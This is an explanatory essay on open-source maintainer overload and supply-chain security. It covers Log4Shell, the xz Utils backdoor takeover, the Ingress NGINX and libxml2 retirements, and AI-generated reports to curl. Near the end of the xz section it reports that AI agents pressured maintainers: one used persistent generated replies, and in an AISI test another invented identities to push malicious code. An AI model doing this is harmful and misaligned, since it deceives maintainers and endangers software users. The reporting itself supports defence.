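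These views are compatible if the team lacked knowledge of a particular kind of attack. In 2013 a reviewer would have needed expertise that few people had to spot the flaw. After the 2016 talk, someone with time to follow security research and compare it with Log4j's features could have made the connection. A shortage of maintainers therefore explains why the flaw went unnoticed for the next five years better than it explains the original mistake. Finding the flaw earlier would not have prevented the disruption because, as the Board noted, users would still have had to find and replace every copy.

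### Most packages depended on Log4j indirectly

Google (2021) found that, as of 16 December, 35,863 packages in the Java registry Maven Central, over 8% of the total, had at least one version that depended on the affected Log4j code. Published vulnerabilities in Java packages affected 2% of the registry on average, with a median below 0.1%. About 7,000 of the affected packages depended on Log4j directly, and the rest, roughly 80%, depended on it through other packages.

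Google's first count included log4j-api, a companion package that turned out to be unaffected. The count for log4j-core alone, which contained the flaw, was just over 17,000 affected packages on 19 December, about 4% of the registry. Google published its detailed breakdown only for the larger group, so the share of indirect users may differ for the smaller one.

For more than 80% of the packages in the larger group, Log4j was more than one level down the chain of dependencies. For most it was five levels down, and for some, nine. Suppose an application uses library A, which uses B, and so on through E, which uses Log4j. E's maintainers have to release a version with the fixed Log4j, then D's have to adopt the new E, and so on up to the application. If each of the five libraries takes two weeks, the fix reaches the application's developers after ten weeks. If any of the five is no longer maintained,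 the fix may never arrive by that route.

Java's conventions add to the delay. Java developers usually specify one exact version of a dependency, so a library still depends on the vulnerable Log4j until someone changes the version number. JavaScript developers on npm often specify a range, and the next build picks up the newest version within it. Ranges spread fixes faster, along with faulty or malicious releases.

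Application developers can override the Log4j version their libraries request by requesting the fixed one directly, because Java's build tools use the version requested nearest the top of the chain. To do so, they have to know that Log4j is there and test that the libraries still work with the newer version. Organisations that buy finished software can't do this and have to wait for their suppliers. Many deleted the vulnerable file from their installations, blocked outgoing connections or took machines off the network until an update arrived.

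About 13% of the affected packages had a fixed version within a week of the disclosure. Google called this a huge effort, but it found that fewer than half of the Java packages affected by earlier critical flaws had ever been fixed.

Downloads have also been slow to shift to fixed versions. Early in 2022, nearly half of all Log4j downloads were still vulnerable, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. In 2025, developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times, and about 13% of those downloads still contained Log4Shell, according to *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* by Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central. In the ten countries with the most developers, the share ranged from 8% to 29%. Sonatype later put the year's total at 42 million vulnerable downloads. This is not a count of exposed systems, since an automated build can download the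 same file many times and not every program that contains Log4j logs text from strangers. But many projects still request a vulnerable version, even though a fix has been available since 2021.

### Were the maintainers quick and their users slow?

The maintainers took 16 days from Chen's first email to a public fix, far less than the 90-day limit that CNCF recommends. The Review Board listed many things that had gone right, including Apache's established process for approving code and its quick recognition of how serious the flaw was. Judged on speed alone, most of the failure was among users, some of whom were still downloading vulnerable versions four years later.

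Even so, some of the maintainers' choices made the users' task harder. They wrote the fix in public and left a release candidate online for three days without an advisory, so anyone watching the project could learn of the flaw before most users did. The Board suggested that projects that work in the open may need to publish advisories at the same time as their fixes. The run of releases also made more work for users, because an organisation that installed 2.15.0 over the first weekend soon had to update again. Defenders told the Board of confusion and "patching fatigue".

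It is less clear that a larger team would have avoided this. Staff with time to test might have turned JNDI off in the first release and saved users at least one round of upgrades, but the leak shortened the time for testing. The maintainers also could not prevent much of the downstream delay, because they had no list of users to warn and no way to replace the copies inside other people's products. After Heartbleed, most operators of popular websites could install one new library on servers they controlled, and many did so within two days. Log4j users first had to search for copies inside hundreds of separate programs.

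### Paid work on Log4j since 2023

The core maintainers had no significant financial support until 2023, when Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, a public body now called the Sovereign Tech Agency, agreed to pay Grobmeier, Karwasz and Yazıcı to work on Log4j. Two of the three prepared to leave full-time jobs. The agency lists the investment as €596,160 for 2023 and 2024. Karwasz, who later became a leader of the project, started contributing only in January 2022, within weeks of the crisis, according to the slides for his talk *What if Log4Shell were to happen today?*

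Much of the money went into work that volunteers had put off. By December 2023 the team had automated its releases and begun publishing a list of components with each one, according to Apache Logging Services' *Receiving Support from the Sovereign Tech Fund* (2023). The agency later paid for outside help. Neighbourhoodie's *NH:STA S01E05 Log4j* (2025) describes its developers' work moving the project's test suites.

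Karwasz reports that building and deploying a version now takes around 30 minutes instead of hours, and that anyone can rebuild a release from the source code and get an identical copy. The team also rewrote its documentation from scratch, because much of what the maintainers knew about safe logging had never been written down. Version 3 will split Log4j into modules, so that programs include only the parts they use.

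Log4j now has a dedicated address for vulnerability reports and a published threat model, which sets out the attacks Log4j should withstand and those that are its users' responsibility. This saves time in triage because the team can reject reports that assume, for example, a malicious administrator. The German agency also funds a bug bounty, which pays people who find flaws. Since July 2024 the programme has brought in 140 reports about Log4j and two sister libraries, which have led to 10 CVEs, so most of the triage still ends without a vulnerability.

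Grobmeier took part in training run by the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund, which also funds projects. During the programme he protected the project's automated build scripts against attackers inserting commands, and worked with the makers of the ScanCode tool to find copies of Log4j hidden in other people's code. GitHub also reports that when he had money to pay team members, many declined because of tax or their existing jobs.

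Log4j's tools have improved much more than its number of maintainers has grown. Karwasz says that two active maintainers do most of the work, and calls this the hardest problem, still unsolved. The team is working towards a rule that someone other than the author must review every change. With only two active maintainers, each would have to review everything the other writes, and the project would stall if either left. Karwasz adds that reviewing is less fun than writing code, and that volunteers resist the shift towards it.

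## The xz Utils backdoor, 2024

xz Utils is a set of tools for compressing files, and many Linux programs use its library, liblzma. In February 2024 one of its two maintainers, who went by the name Jia Tan, published a release that contained a backdoor, a hidden way into servers that ran it. The flaws in OpenSSL and Log4j were mistakes that reviewers missed. At xz the attacker had become one of the reviewers, by offering help to a maintainer who needed it.

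### How a compression library reached the login service

The Finnish programmer Lasse Collin designed the .xz file format between 2005 and 2008, with help from others. Its files are about 30% smaller than files made with the older gzip. Linux distributions, which assemble thousands of open source packages into an operating system, adopted the format for software archives and the Linux kernel. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz Utils. Collin maintained xz Utils as an unpaid hobby.

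The backdoor targeted sshd, the OpenSSH program that controls who can log in to a server over a network. OpenSSH does not itself use liblzma, xz's compression library. But Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora had modified sshd to report to systemd, the program that starts and supervises other services, and the library they used for this depended on liblzma. As a result, liblzma's code ran inside sshd on those systems. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS had not made this change, so their versions of sshd did not load liblzma.

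### From first patch to maintainer

Russ Cox, a Google researcher, reconstructed the takeover from public emails and the project's code history in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Tan sent a first patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021, adding a small file of settings for text editors. The patches that followed look harmless even in hindsight, and Collin began merging them in February 2022.

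The complaints started that April, when someone using the name Jigar Kumar wrote that one of Tan's patches was taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four others. On 19 May, someone writing as Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of xz was still maintained. Collin apologised for being slow, said his resources were too limited, and mentioned that Tan had been helping him privately and might get a bigger role.

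The messages became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer and that the current one had "lost interest or doesn't care to maintain anymore". Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that "my ability to care has been fairly limited", mostly because of long-term mental health problems, and reminded the list that xz was an unpaid hobby. Two weeks later Ens expressed sympathy, added that "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over one of the two versions. On 29 June Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

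Tan's rights then grew in steps:

| Date | What Tan gained |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | Bug reports, when Collin replaced his own address with one that reached both of them |
| 30 December 2022 | Merging changes directly (the first known instance) |
| 18 March 2023 | Publishing releases, starting with version 5.4.2 |
| 20 March 2023 | Results from Google's free fuzzing service, which Tan redirected to an address of their own |
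| 19 January 2024 | Control of the project's web page |

By the spring of 2023, someone Collin knew only online could merge code, publish it and receive reports of flaws in it.

Kumar and Ens were probably invented. The security journalist Brian Krebs noted that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in data breaches. According to The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack*, some of the accounts had encryption keys created on the day of their first message or a few days earlier, though a new key doesn't always mean a new account, since users can replace their keys.

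Cox concludes that the pressure on Collin worked, but it may have mattered less than he suggests. Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Tan on 19 May, before the harshest messages arrived. Collin was short of time, and Tan was doing useful work. The complaints probably hastened a decision he was already close to making.

### Two releases and a campaign to spread them

On 23 February 2024 Tan added some binary files to the project's test data. A compression library needs test files that nobody can read by eye, and these hid most of the backdoor. They did nothing by themselves, and the instructions that unpacked them were only in the release archive that Tan built for version 5.6.0 the next day, so anyone who read the public repository would have missed them. Release archives often include generated build files that the repository lacks, and one more attracted no notice. On an affected server,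 whoever held the attacker's private key could run commands without logging in.

Debian added 5.6.0 to its development version on 26 February, and the next day Tan began emailing a Fedora packager to get it into Fedora 40. The backdoor then malfunctioned, and from 4 March Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors, reported problems in liblzma on Red Hat's systems. Tan invented an explanation for the errors and published 5.6.1, which contained a repaired backdoor, on 9 March.

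On 25 March an account named Hans Jansen asked Debian to adopt version 5.6.1. The account had appeared once before, in June 2023, to contribute a performance improvement that the backdoor later relied on. According to *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published by the security company Kaspersky on Securelist, two more unknown accounts wrote within a day that they had seen the errors too and wanted the update. The accounts were in effect citing a bug in the backdoor as a reason to install an improved version of it.

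Thorsten Glaser, a Debian developer, disliked that such a large update came from someone other than the package's maintainer, and asked the maintainer whether he was still active and well. One of the unknown accounts answered that the maintainer had uploaded nothing for five years and that the fix should not wait for a policy debate. If the maintainer had been inactive that long, Debian's packaging of xz was also short of maintainer time. Debian adopted 5.6.1 on 27 March.

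### How Andres Freund found it

Over several weeks, Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed Valgrind errors and SSH logins that used too much processor time on Debian's development version. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that he traced the delay to liblzma and first suspected Debian's package. He then found that the project's own release archives contained a line missing from its repository.

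Freund did not report the problem to xz, because its maintainers appeared to be involved. Coordinated disclosure assumes that the maintainers are honest, but reports sent to the project's address reached the attacker. He instead wrote to Debian's security team and to the private list that distributions share. Debian went back to an older version on 28 March, and Freund published his findings the next day, 34 days after the release of 5.6.0.

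The backdoored versions had reached Debian's unstable and testing editions, Fedora's development edition and the Fedora 40 beta, but no stable release of the three distributions whose sshd loaded liblzma. The final version of Fedora 40 and a new Ubuntu release were both due in April. Tan had asked Ubuntu to take 5.6.1 on the day Freund sent his private report. Aeva Black of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, one of five open source experts interviewed for DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024), knew of no break-in that used the backdoor.

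Another change might have defeated the attack anyway. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop linking to liblzma, as part of an effort to reduce its dependencies, and the project merged the proposal on 5 March. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, speculated that this made the attacker rush. The change would have protected only distributions that had moved to the newer systemd, and those preparing April releases might not have done so in time.

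### Did openness or luck catch the backdoor?

Tobie Langel, a board member of the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, told DFRLab that "open source saved the day", since no outsider could have investigated a closed product in the same way. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation made the same point to The Intercept. Stewart Scott of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said that repeated reliance on single analysts made him nervous, though he acknowledged that such cases may simply get more coverage. *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026), a book about the case, attributes the discovery to "a chain of luck and hard-won instinct".

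Luck explains the first step in the backdoor's discovery better than access to the source code does. Freund noticed a delay and some errors, which came from faults in the attacker's code and would have shown up in closed software too. Nobody found the backdoor by reading the source in the five weeks it was available. A faster version that passed Valgrind's checks might well have reached stable releases.

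After that, openness made the difference because Freund could trace the delay to liblzma, compare the release archive with the repository and publish the evidence, and others could then analyze the code. The distributions also gained time by trying new versions in their development editions first. That practice depends little on openness or luck, and companies that sell closed software can adopt it.

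No one can infer from one failed attempt how many others have succeeded. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that luck is not a sustainable defence and that a software bill of materials would probably not have exposed the backdoor. The bill would have listed a genuine release of xz, published by a genuine maintainer.

### Why an offer of help was the way in

Attackers need a maintainer's rights to publish code. Scott told DFRLab that overworked maintainers have more reason to bring in new people and less time to vet them. Dominic Tarr, who handed over an npm package years earlier, also thought he was accepting help.

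Tan did useful work, which made the account harder to suspect. According to Securelist, it wrote more than 500 patches across several projects. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) identifies malicious code in only eight of Tan's commits to xz and describes such a contributor as hard to tell from an enthusiastic honest one.

Nobody has identified the person or group behind the account. Kaspersky's researchers considered a small team, one person running several identities, and a genuine contributor who was recruited or manipulated in early 2024. They noted that Tan made the malicious commits at hours that did not match earlier work. If Tan was a genuine contributor until 2024, a background check in 2022 would have found nothing. The invented supporters' complaints in 2022 make this less likely, because somebody seems to have been preparing the attack by then, although Kaspersky allowed that the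 complaints could have been a coincidence.

More maintainers would have helped in some ways. A second trustworthy volunteer in 2021 would have answered the patches that Kumar complained about and left Collin with less reason to promote a stranger. OpenSSL's two-approval rule would have required another person to review the test files, though nobody can read those. The rule would not have covered the build instructions, because Tan never submitted them to the repository. To catch those, somebody would have had to check how Tan produced the archive, which even well-staffed projects skip.

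Paying Collin might have given him more time for the project, but he said his capacity was limited mainly by his health, which a salary might not have improved.

### What projects and distributions changed

GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and reinstated Collin's on 2 April 2024. Collin writes in Tukaani's *xz backdoor* that he moved the project's web pages back to his own server because Tan had never had access to it. On 29 May he released a clean version, 5.6.2, along with notes on his review of the code. He left the eight malicious commits in the public history because their files are harmless without the trigger. Collin has accepted donations since January 2025. He has promised an article on what others can learn from the attack but has not set a date.

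Arch Linux began building xz directly from the repository on 28 March, and Haiku, another operating system, did the same two days later. This avoids the release archive, where Tan had hidden a trigger that was not in the repository. A more general fix would be to compare every release with its source automatically. Christopher Robinson, then at Intel and chair of OpenSSF's technical council, told DFRLab in 2024 that people were experimenting with tools for this.

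Guidance for maintainers changed quickly. Ginn and Arasaratnam, in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, advised projects to have a second developer review even a maintainer's changes, limit unreadable files, restrict publishing rights and periodically check who holds them. They conceded that these steps would not stop a persistent attacker. Black pointed out that such practices work less well in projects with one or a few maintainers, the projects most at risk.

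Fedora, a large volunteer project, was slow to act on the warning from the xz attack. Its developers discussed requiring two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. Daniel Berrangé of Red Hat recalled on Fedora's mailing list in June 2026 that the only outcome was a sentence in the documentation saying its most trusted packagers "should" use it. Some of them had threatened to leave if it became a requirement. Another developer attributed the delay to everybody being busy and nobody making it a priority. Two-factor login would not have stopped Tan, who used their own account, but it does protect maintainers from account theft.

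### Later attempts, up to 2026

Ginn and Arasaratnam also reported an attempt that resembled the one on xz. In 2024 the OpenJS Foundation received a series of similar emails under different names, asking it to fix unspecified critical vulnerabilities in a popular JavaScript project and to make the sender a maintainer. The foundation refused. Its team noticed a similar pattern in two popular JavaScript projects outside the foundation and reported it to CISA. The emails to the foundation went to a council with written policies, while Collin had to answer his alone. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the senders had done little work for the project and were easier to refuse than Tan.

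The method also predates the xz attack. Willison (2024) relays an account from Hans-Christoph Steiner of F-Droid, an open source app store for Android. Some years earlier, a newcomer had offered an improvement to F-Droid's search that users often requested and the maintainers had no time to write. Unknown accounts pressed the maintainers to merge it, and the code turned out to contain a serious vulnerability.

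By 2026 attackers had found that taking over a trusted person's account is much quicker than earning trust. North Korean hackers spent weeks deceiving a maintainer of Axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests. According to Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating*, they set up a fake Slack workspace and a fake video call, during which the maintainer installed what looked like a software update. This gave them the access to put malware into packages with over 100 million downloads a week. In a description quoted in *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering* (Willison, 2026), the maintainer stressed how professional it all looked. On 7 April OpenSSF warned of a similar campaign against open source developers on Slack in *Potential Malicious Campaign Underway Targeting Open Source Developers via Slack*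 (Robinson, 2026). Attackers who tampered with LiteLLM, which gives programs a single interface to many companies' language models, used a leaked key and stolen tokens, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

AI agents can now apply the pressure that Kumar and Ens applied by email. In May 2026 an agent working through a Fedora contributor's account submitted an incorrect fix to Anaconda, Fedora's installer, and answered each objection with more generated text until it wore down a maintainer, who merged the fix. The account's owner said somebody had stolen the password. The Anaconda team reversed the change, but two related ones had already gone out in a release, according to the Linux news site It's FOSS. There is no sign that the fix was malicious.

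A more serious attempt took place that July, during a hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an AI agent invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused after a bystander publicly warned that the code contained malware, according to SC Media (2026). AISI had switched off the safeguards that public versions of the models have, and it cautioned against reading too much into a few events. The agent's campaign lasted three days at most, while Tan had worked on xz for over two years.

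### What suspicion costs honest newcomers

Several researchers have tried to detect such takeovers early. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) divides the xz attack into three stages, which are harmless contributions, growing control and the backdoor itself. It proposes watching both the code and the relations between contributors for signs of the second stage. Detecting an attack then is sensible because by the third stage the attacker can already publish. But most people who take on more responsibility in a small project show much the same signs.

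Suppose 10,000 newcomers a year gain merge rights in widely used projects, and five of them are attackers. A detector that flags 80% of attackers and 5% of everybody else would flag four attackers and about 500 honest people. Someone would have to investigate them all, and small projects have nobody to do it. An attacker who learned what the detector looked for could also evade detection.

Simple rules have a similar problem. In 2026, mainly because of a flood of AI-generated submissions, GitHub let projects limit how many pull requests an outsider may have open. In October it added automatic exemptions for people with older accounts or enough merged work. Toomore Chiang argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (2026) that the limits reduce the volume of submissions but do not settle whom to trust, since the malicious xz releases came from an account the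 project already trusted. Tan's GitHub account was nine months old when Tan sent the first patch and soon had plenty of accepted work, so it would probably have qualified for an exemption that a sincere beginner would have to wait for.

Langel warned against "an excessive crackdown" that would alienate volunteers. Robinson thought that employee-style background checks would be neither affordable nor acceptable in open source. Black advised maintainers of widely used system libraries to be wary of strangers who seem too eager for merge rights. Her advice is easier to follow where several maintainers can share the work while they get to know a newcomer. A lone maintainer who follows it has to work alone for longer, and burnout is already the top concern of maintainers of large projects, according to a Linux Foundation survey reported in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source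 projects* (Zorz, 2026).

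## Ingress NGINX and libxml2: maintainers who stopped

Lasse Collin kept xz going by sharing its maintenance with someone who proved untrustworthy. Overloaded maintainers can also stop, as those of two widely used projects decided to do in 2025. Ingress NGINX, which directs outside traffic to programs running on Kubernetes, shut down on a date announced in advance. libxml2, a library that reads XML (a common text format for structured data), lost its only maintainer and then found two new ones.

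### An example that became the default

Kubernetes runs programs across a group of servers called a cluster. To let visitors reach those programs, an operator writes a set of rules, called an Ingress, that match web addresses to programs. A controller then turns the rules into settings for a web server. Ingress NGINX was a controller for nginx, a popular open source web server that other people maintain. Kubernetes developers wrote it early on as an example controller, according to Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025). It spread because it had many features and worked with any cloud provider.

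In March 2025, Kubernetes' *Ingress-nginx CVE-2025-1974* (2025) estimated that over 40% of clusters used Ingress NGINX. In January 2026, Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026), a joint statement by two of the project's committees, gave an estimate of about half of "cloud native environments". That figure came from Datadog, which sells monitoring software. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Kubernetes project issues warning on Ingress NGINX retirement* (2026), it was based on Datadog's own telemetry, so it probably describes Datadog's customers better than it describes everyone else. The two estimates count different things, so they do not show that use was growing.

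For years one or two people did all the development, after work and at weekends. In 2025 they were Marco Ebert and James Strong. Many users valued a feature called snippets, which let them add almost any nginx setting to a rule. This meant anyone who could write a rule could change how the web server behaved, and the maintainers came to regard the feature as a serious security flaw. By then too many users relied on this kind of flexibility for two people to redesign the controller.

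### The flaws of March 2025

Before accepting a new rule, the controller built a trial nginx configuration from it and had nginx test the result. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that they could insert their own settings into the trial configuration and make nginx run their code during the test. Any program on the cluster's internal network could send such a rule without a password. Because the controller could by default read every password and key stored in the cluster, an attacker could take over the whole cluster. Kubernetes rated the worst of the five flaws 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Wiz's *IngressNightmare* reported more than 6,500 clusters that exposed the vulnerable component to the internet.

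Wiz sent its first report on 31 December 2024, and Kubernetes acknowledged it three days later. In January Kubernetes proposed fixes for three of the flaws, and Wiz bypassed each one within one to four days. In February the developers gave up on repairing the worst flaw and instead removed the trial run from the controller's checks. They published the fixed versions on 24 March, 83 days after the first report and inside the usual 90-day disclosure limit. Kubernetes' security committee shared the work, and few projects with two maintainers can count on such help. Even so, Wiz did much of the checking that a second reviewer would normally do.

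### Looking for help

The maintainers of Ingress NGINX had been asking for help since the 2023 KubeCon, the main Kubernetes conference. In 2024 they announced that they would wind the controller down and build a replacement, InGate, with other Kubernetes developers. Almost no one offered to help with either, and InGate was never developed enough to replace the controller. In November 2025 Kubernetes announced that it would retire both projects and that fixes for Ingress NGINX would end in March 2026.

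The announcement surprised some users. In *ingress nginx EOL*, posted to a Kubernetes mailing list, Ayo (2025) asked how to keep the security updates coming, since their organisation relied heavily on the controller. Benjamin Elder, a Kubernetes contributor, replied that the time to do that was more than a year earlier: "Open source is built on trust, and building trust takes time." He pointed to a notice that had long been pinned to the project's issue tracker. Ayo answered that the notice had promised monthly releases and fixes for vulnerabilities, which did not sound like a project about to close.

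Another participant suggested that the companies relying on the controller pay its maintainers to work on it full time. Strong replied that money was not the problem. Neither maintainer had ever worked on it as part of a job, and they wanted their time and energy for life outside open source. A salary might not have kept them, just as it might not have helped Collin. Companies could instead have assigned some of their own engineers to the project years earlier, when the maintainers still had time to get to know them. Elder's answer also explains why Kubernetes did not hand the project to whoever offered in November. A stranger with the right to publish the controller could have attacked a large share of the world's clusters.

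The committees went further in January, writing that the controller's design made it impossible to maintain safely even with more people. The Stack's *There is no number of maintainers of dedicated engineers* quotes Tabitha Sable, a co-chair of the Kubernetes security group, who once called the project "a never-ending CVE piñata". The four high-severity flaws made public on 2 February 2026 support the committees' view. But companies with paid staff kept patching the old code after the Kubernetes project stopped, so it could be kept going for a while. The committees' case is stronger for the long run, because a patch does not change a design that lets users write raw settings for the web server.

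### How users responded

The Kubernetes project gave users four months to replace Ingress NGINX. No alternative was a drop-in replacement, because users had written their rules around the controller's particular features. The project recommended Gateway API, its newer system for describing traffic rules.

After the announcement, some large users pushed their teams to switch. The physics laboratory CERN ran Ingress NGINX in about 60% of its deployments at the end of 2025, according to CNCF (2026), a collection of users' experiences. CERN listed the remaining deployments, urged their owners to switch and offered a second controller, Traefik, to those who could not yet use Gateway API. Some Boeing teams were already moving to another system, and the retirement sped up the move for the rest. CERN concluded that Ingress NGINX was not as well maintained as the main Kubernetes code, even though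 the two sat alongside each other on GitHub. Ayo had written that security researchers could trust a project because Kubernetes hosted it.

Other users heard about the retirement too late or put off migrating. Heinan Cabouly, who leads a team at a medical device company, said in TechTarget's *CNCF Ingress Nginx retirement could leave some users at risk* that his company learned of it only when it upgraded Kubernetes in early 2026. He estimated that migrating would take about nine months under medical regulations. Varun Raj, who runs platforms at a consulting firm, said that well-organised teams were already migrating, while others were waiting because nothing had broken.

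The Kubernetes project published what it called the final versions of Ingress NGINX on 13 March, and one more release followed six days later. Strong (2026) wrote in *Ingress-nginx final releases* that the security committee would still assign CVEs to new flaws in the controller's own code but would not fix them. The CVEs at least give security scanners entries to match.

Several companies offered ways to gain time. Chainguard's *Fork Yeah* announced a free copy of the code with updated libraries and best-effort security fixes, but no further development. Chainguard also sells a version with guaranteed repair times. According to *Ingress-NGINX Is Retired* (Allewijn, 2026), Microsoft kept issuing critical patches for the version built into its Kubernetes service, but only until November 2026.

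### Flaws without a fix

On 13 May 2026, seven weeks after Kubernetes closed the repository to changes, the developers of nginx fixed a serious flaw that had been in their code since 2008. The controller's images contain their own copy of nginx, so updating nginx on the server did not protect the controller. Patch Day Alert's *Ingress-nginx got archived in March. The first critical CVE arrived in May* reports that attacks on nginx servers began three days after the fix. On most modern Linux systems an attacker could reliably crash the server, but running code on it was much harder. Only certain settings were vulnerable. Administrators could change them, but had to check every rule in the cluster.

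If the project had still been active, its maintainers could have built a new image with the fixed nginx, and users could have installed it as an ordinary update. After the retirement, users who did not want a company's patched copy had to rewrite their settings or replace the controller. HeroDevs sells such a copy, and F5, the company behind nginx, pointed users to its commercial controller, so both stood to gain from the users' difficulty.

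In November F5 patched five critical flaws, collectively called NGINX2Root, that could let strangers run code on a server. *F5 Patches Critical NGINX2Root Flaws as PoC Exploits Go Public* (Arghire, 2026) reports that working attacks were already public. The retired controller again got no fix. Martin Ehrnst, a Norwegian consultant who has moved several clusters off it, said in *Kritiske Nginx-hull kan slippe hackere inn i Kubernetes* (Jørgenrud, 2026) that he thought a very large number of affected systems were uncounted. He feared that many people had put off the move until the last minute, and advised everyone still on the controller to immediately turn off HTTP/2, a version of the web's transfer protocol.

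Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what share of clusters still ran the controller after March. Patch Day Alert wrote that most had not finished moving, but gave no data. Vendors such as Traefik's maker have announced large customers who switched, but those announcements don't show how much migration remains.

### libxml2 and the end of embargoes

libxml2 went through a similar decline with less support behind it. Nick Wellnhofer began contributing regularly around 2013 and was its maintainer by 2015. In May 2025 he announced on the project's issue tracker that he was spending several hours a week on security reports, and that an unpaid volunteer could not keep this up. Gooding (2025), in *libxml2 Maintainer Ends Embargoed Vulnerability Reports, Citing Unsustainable Burden*, adds that many of the reports were of doubtful severity. He would no longer keep reported flaws secret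 while he worked on a fix, and would treat them like any other bug.

Embargoes give the maintainer deadlines to meet and private correspondence to handle, and they prevent anyone outside the small group from helping. Large companies gain most from the secrecy because they have the staff to prepare an update before the announcement. Wellnhofer called their conduct irresponsible and wrote, as quoted by OSnews, "They only try to fix symptoms." According to the Linux news site LWN, libxml2 had received about $11,000 in total, $10,000 of it from Google. In June, developers of the database PostgreSQL, which can use libxml2, discussed the problem in *libxml2 author overwhelmed with security requests* (Momjian, 2025), and one suggested that companies doing business with PostgreSQL pay for more of Wellnhofer's time.

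Under the new policy the project publishes flaws before fixes exist, so that people other than the maintainer can write them. It had published five this way by 16 June, according to *5 security issues disclosed in libxml2* (Coopersmith, 2025), a post to a mailing list that many Linux distributions follow. Publishing early does users little harm if a flaw is minor and can only crash a program, but if the flaw lets an attacker run code, someone may exploit it before a volunteer writes a fix. However, Wellnhofer had said that he could not go on fixing flaws promptly in secret, so keeping them private would not have produced prompt fixes either.

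Wellnhofer also warned in the project's description that a single volunteer maintained the software, that it was badly tested, and that "it is foolish to use this software to process untrusted data." Many products use it to do so. A developer who chose libxml2 directly might see the warning, but one who got the library as a transitive dependency almost certainly would not.

He resigned in September. Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Maintainer Steps Down* reports that he gave no reason and promised only to fix newly introduced faults in the latest version until the end of 2025. Given his complaints in May, overload is the obvious explanation, though he may have had other reasons. A later notice in the repository, quoted in Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Becomes Officially Unmaintained After Maintainer Steps Down*, described the project as unmaintained and linked to its known security problems. Two new developers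 had taken over by 23 December, according to Hackaday's *libxml2 Narrowly Avoids Becoming Unmaintained* (2025).

The new libxml2 maintainers now hold the same powers that Jia Tan gained at xz. But Wellnhofer had announced the vacancy months earlier, so other developers knew to expect new maintainers and could look at who was taking over. Collin's handover at xz had been mostly private. Public notice gives more people a reason to check newcomers, though it does not prove that they are honest.

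### How common is quitting?

The best-known figures on maintainers' pay come from Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of business customers. In its 2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers, 60% described themselves as unpaid hobbyists, and 60% had quit a project or considered quitting one.

The respondents chose to answer, so they were not a random sample of maintainers. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, which would raise the figures, while those who had left open source altogether were harder to reach, which would lower them. Tidelift also had a commercial interest in showing that maintainers needed pay. The second figure combines people who thought about quitting with people who did, and it counts someone who maintains ten projects and dropped one as having quit. It shows that thinking about quitting is common, but not how many important projects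 are about to lose their maintainers.

Burnout was the top concern of maintainers of large projects in the Linux Foundation's 2026 survey, but the survey did not measure how many maintainers left. Counts from package registries do not depend on who chooses to answer a survey or how they feel. About half of the most downloaded npm packages have a single maintainer, though this count cannot show which maintainers are close to leaving.

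### Announced retirement or silent neglect

libxslt, a companion library to libxml2 that transforms XML documents, shows what happens without an announcement. In June 2025 Alan Coopersmith of Oracle mentioned, in the discussion about libxml2, that libxslt had no active maintainer and three unfixed security flaws. By 11 July two of the three were public, Coopersmith reported. Anyone who relied on libxslt and did not follow that mailing list could easily have assumed that somebody was still looking after it.

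Compared with this, the retirement of Ingress NGINX was a success. Users had a retirement date and a list of alternatives, and companies had time to prepare patched copies. CERN could find its remaining installations and move them before the May flaw. If Ebert and Strong had stopped without announcing it, the code would have been just as vulnerable, and far fewer people would have known.

The announcement did much less for users who never saw it or did not act on it. Their controllers kept working, and as Allewijn points out, nobody gets an alert when a component loses support. Attackers could now be sure that new flaws would stay unfixed. Some of these users would have been exposed anyway, since many people do not install available fixes, as the Log4j downloads show. The retirement most harmed users who installed updates promptly but could not replace the controller in time.

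A longer notice period would have helped Cabouly's company, which needed about five months more than it got. But someone would have had to write the fixes during those months, and the two people who had been writing them wanted to stop. One option is for a company to keep patching the software for its own customers, as Microsoft did until November.

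## curl and the rise in AI-assisted security reports

AI tools increased the security work at curl, the data-transfer tool, without any jump in its use. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimated about 30 billion installations early in 2026 and gave the same figure in November. By May the project was receiving security reports at four to five times the rate of 2024. Most of the extra reports in 2025 were false, but from the spring of 2026 most described real bugs, which took the maintainers more work because they could not dismiss them.

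### False reports and the end of the bounty

Writing a security report used to take effort, which put off most people who had nothing to report. A language model removes that effort for the sender, but maintainers still have to check every claim. In May 2025 someone sent curl a report of a flaw in its HTTP/3 code, with debugger output. The function it named did not exist, and the output was invented. Stenberg admitted to wasting far too much time on it, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), LWN's account of a talk he gave that February.

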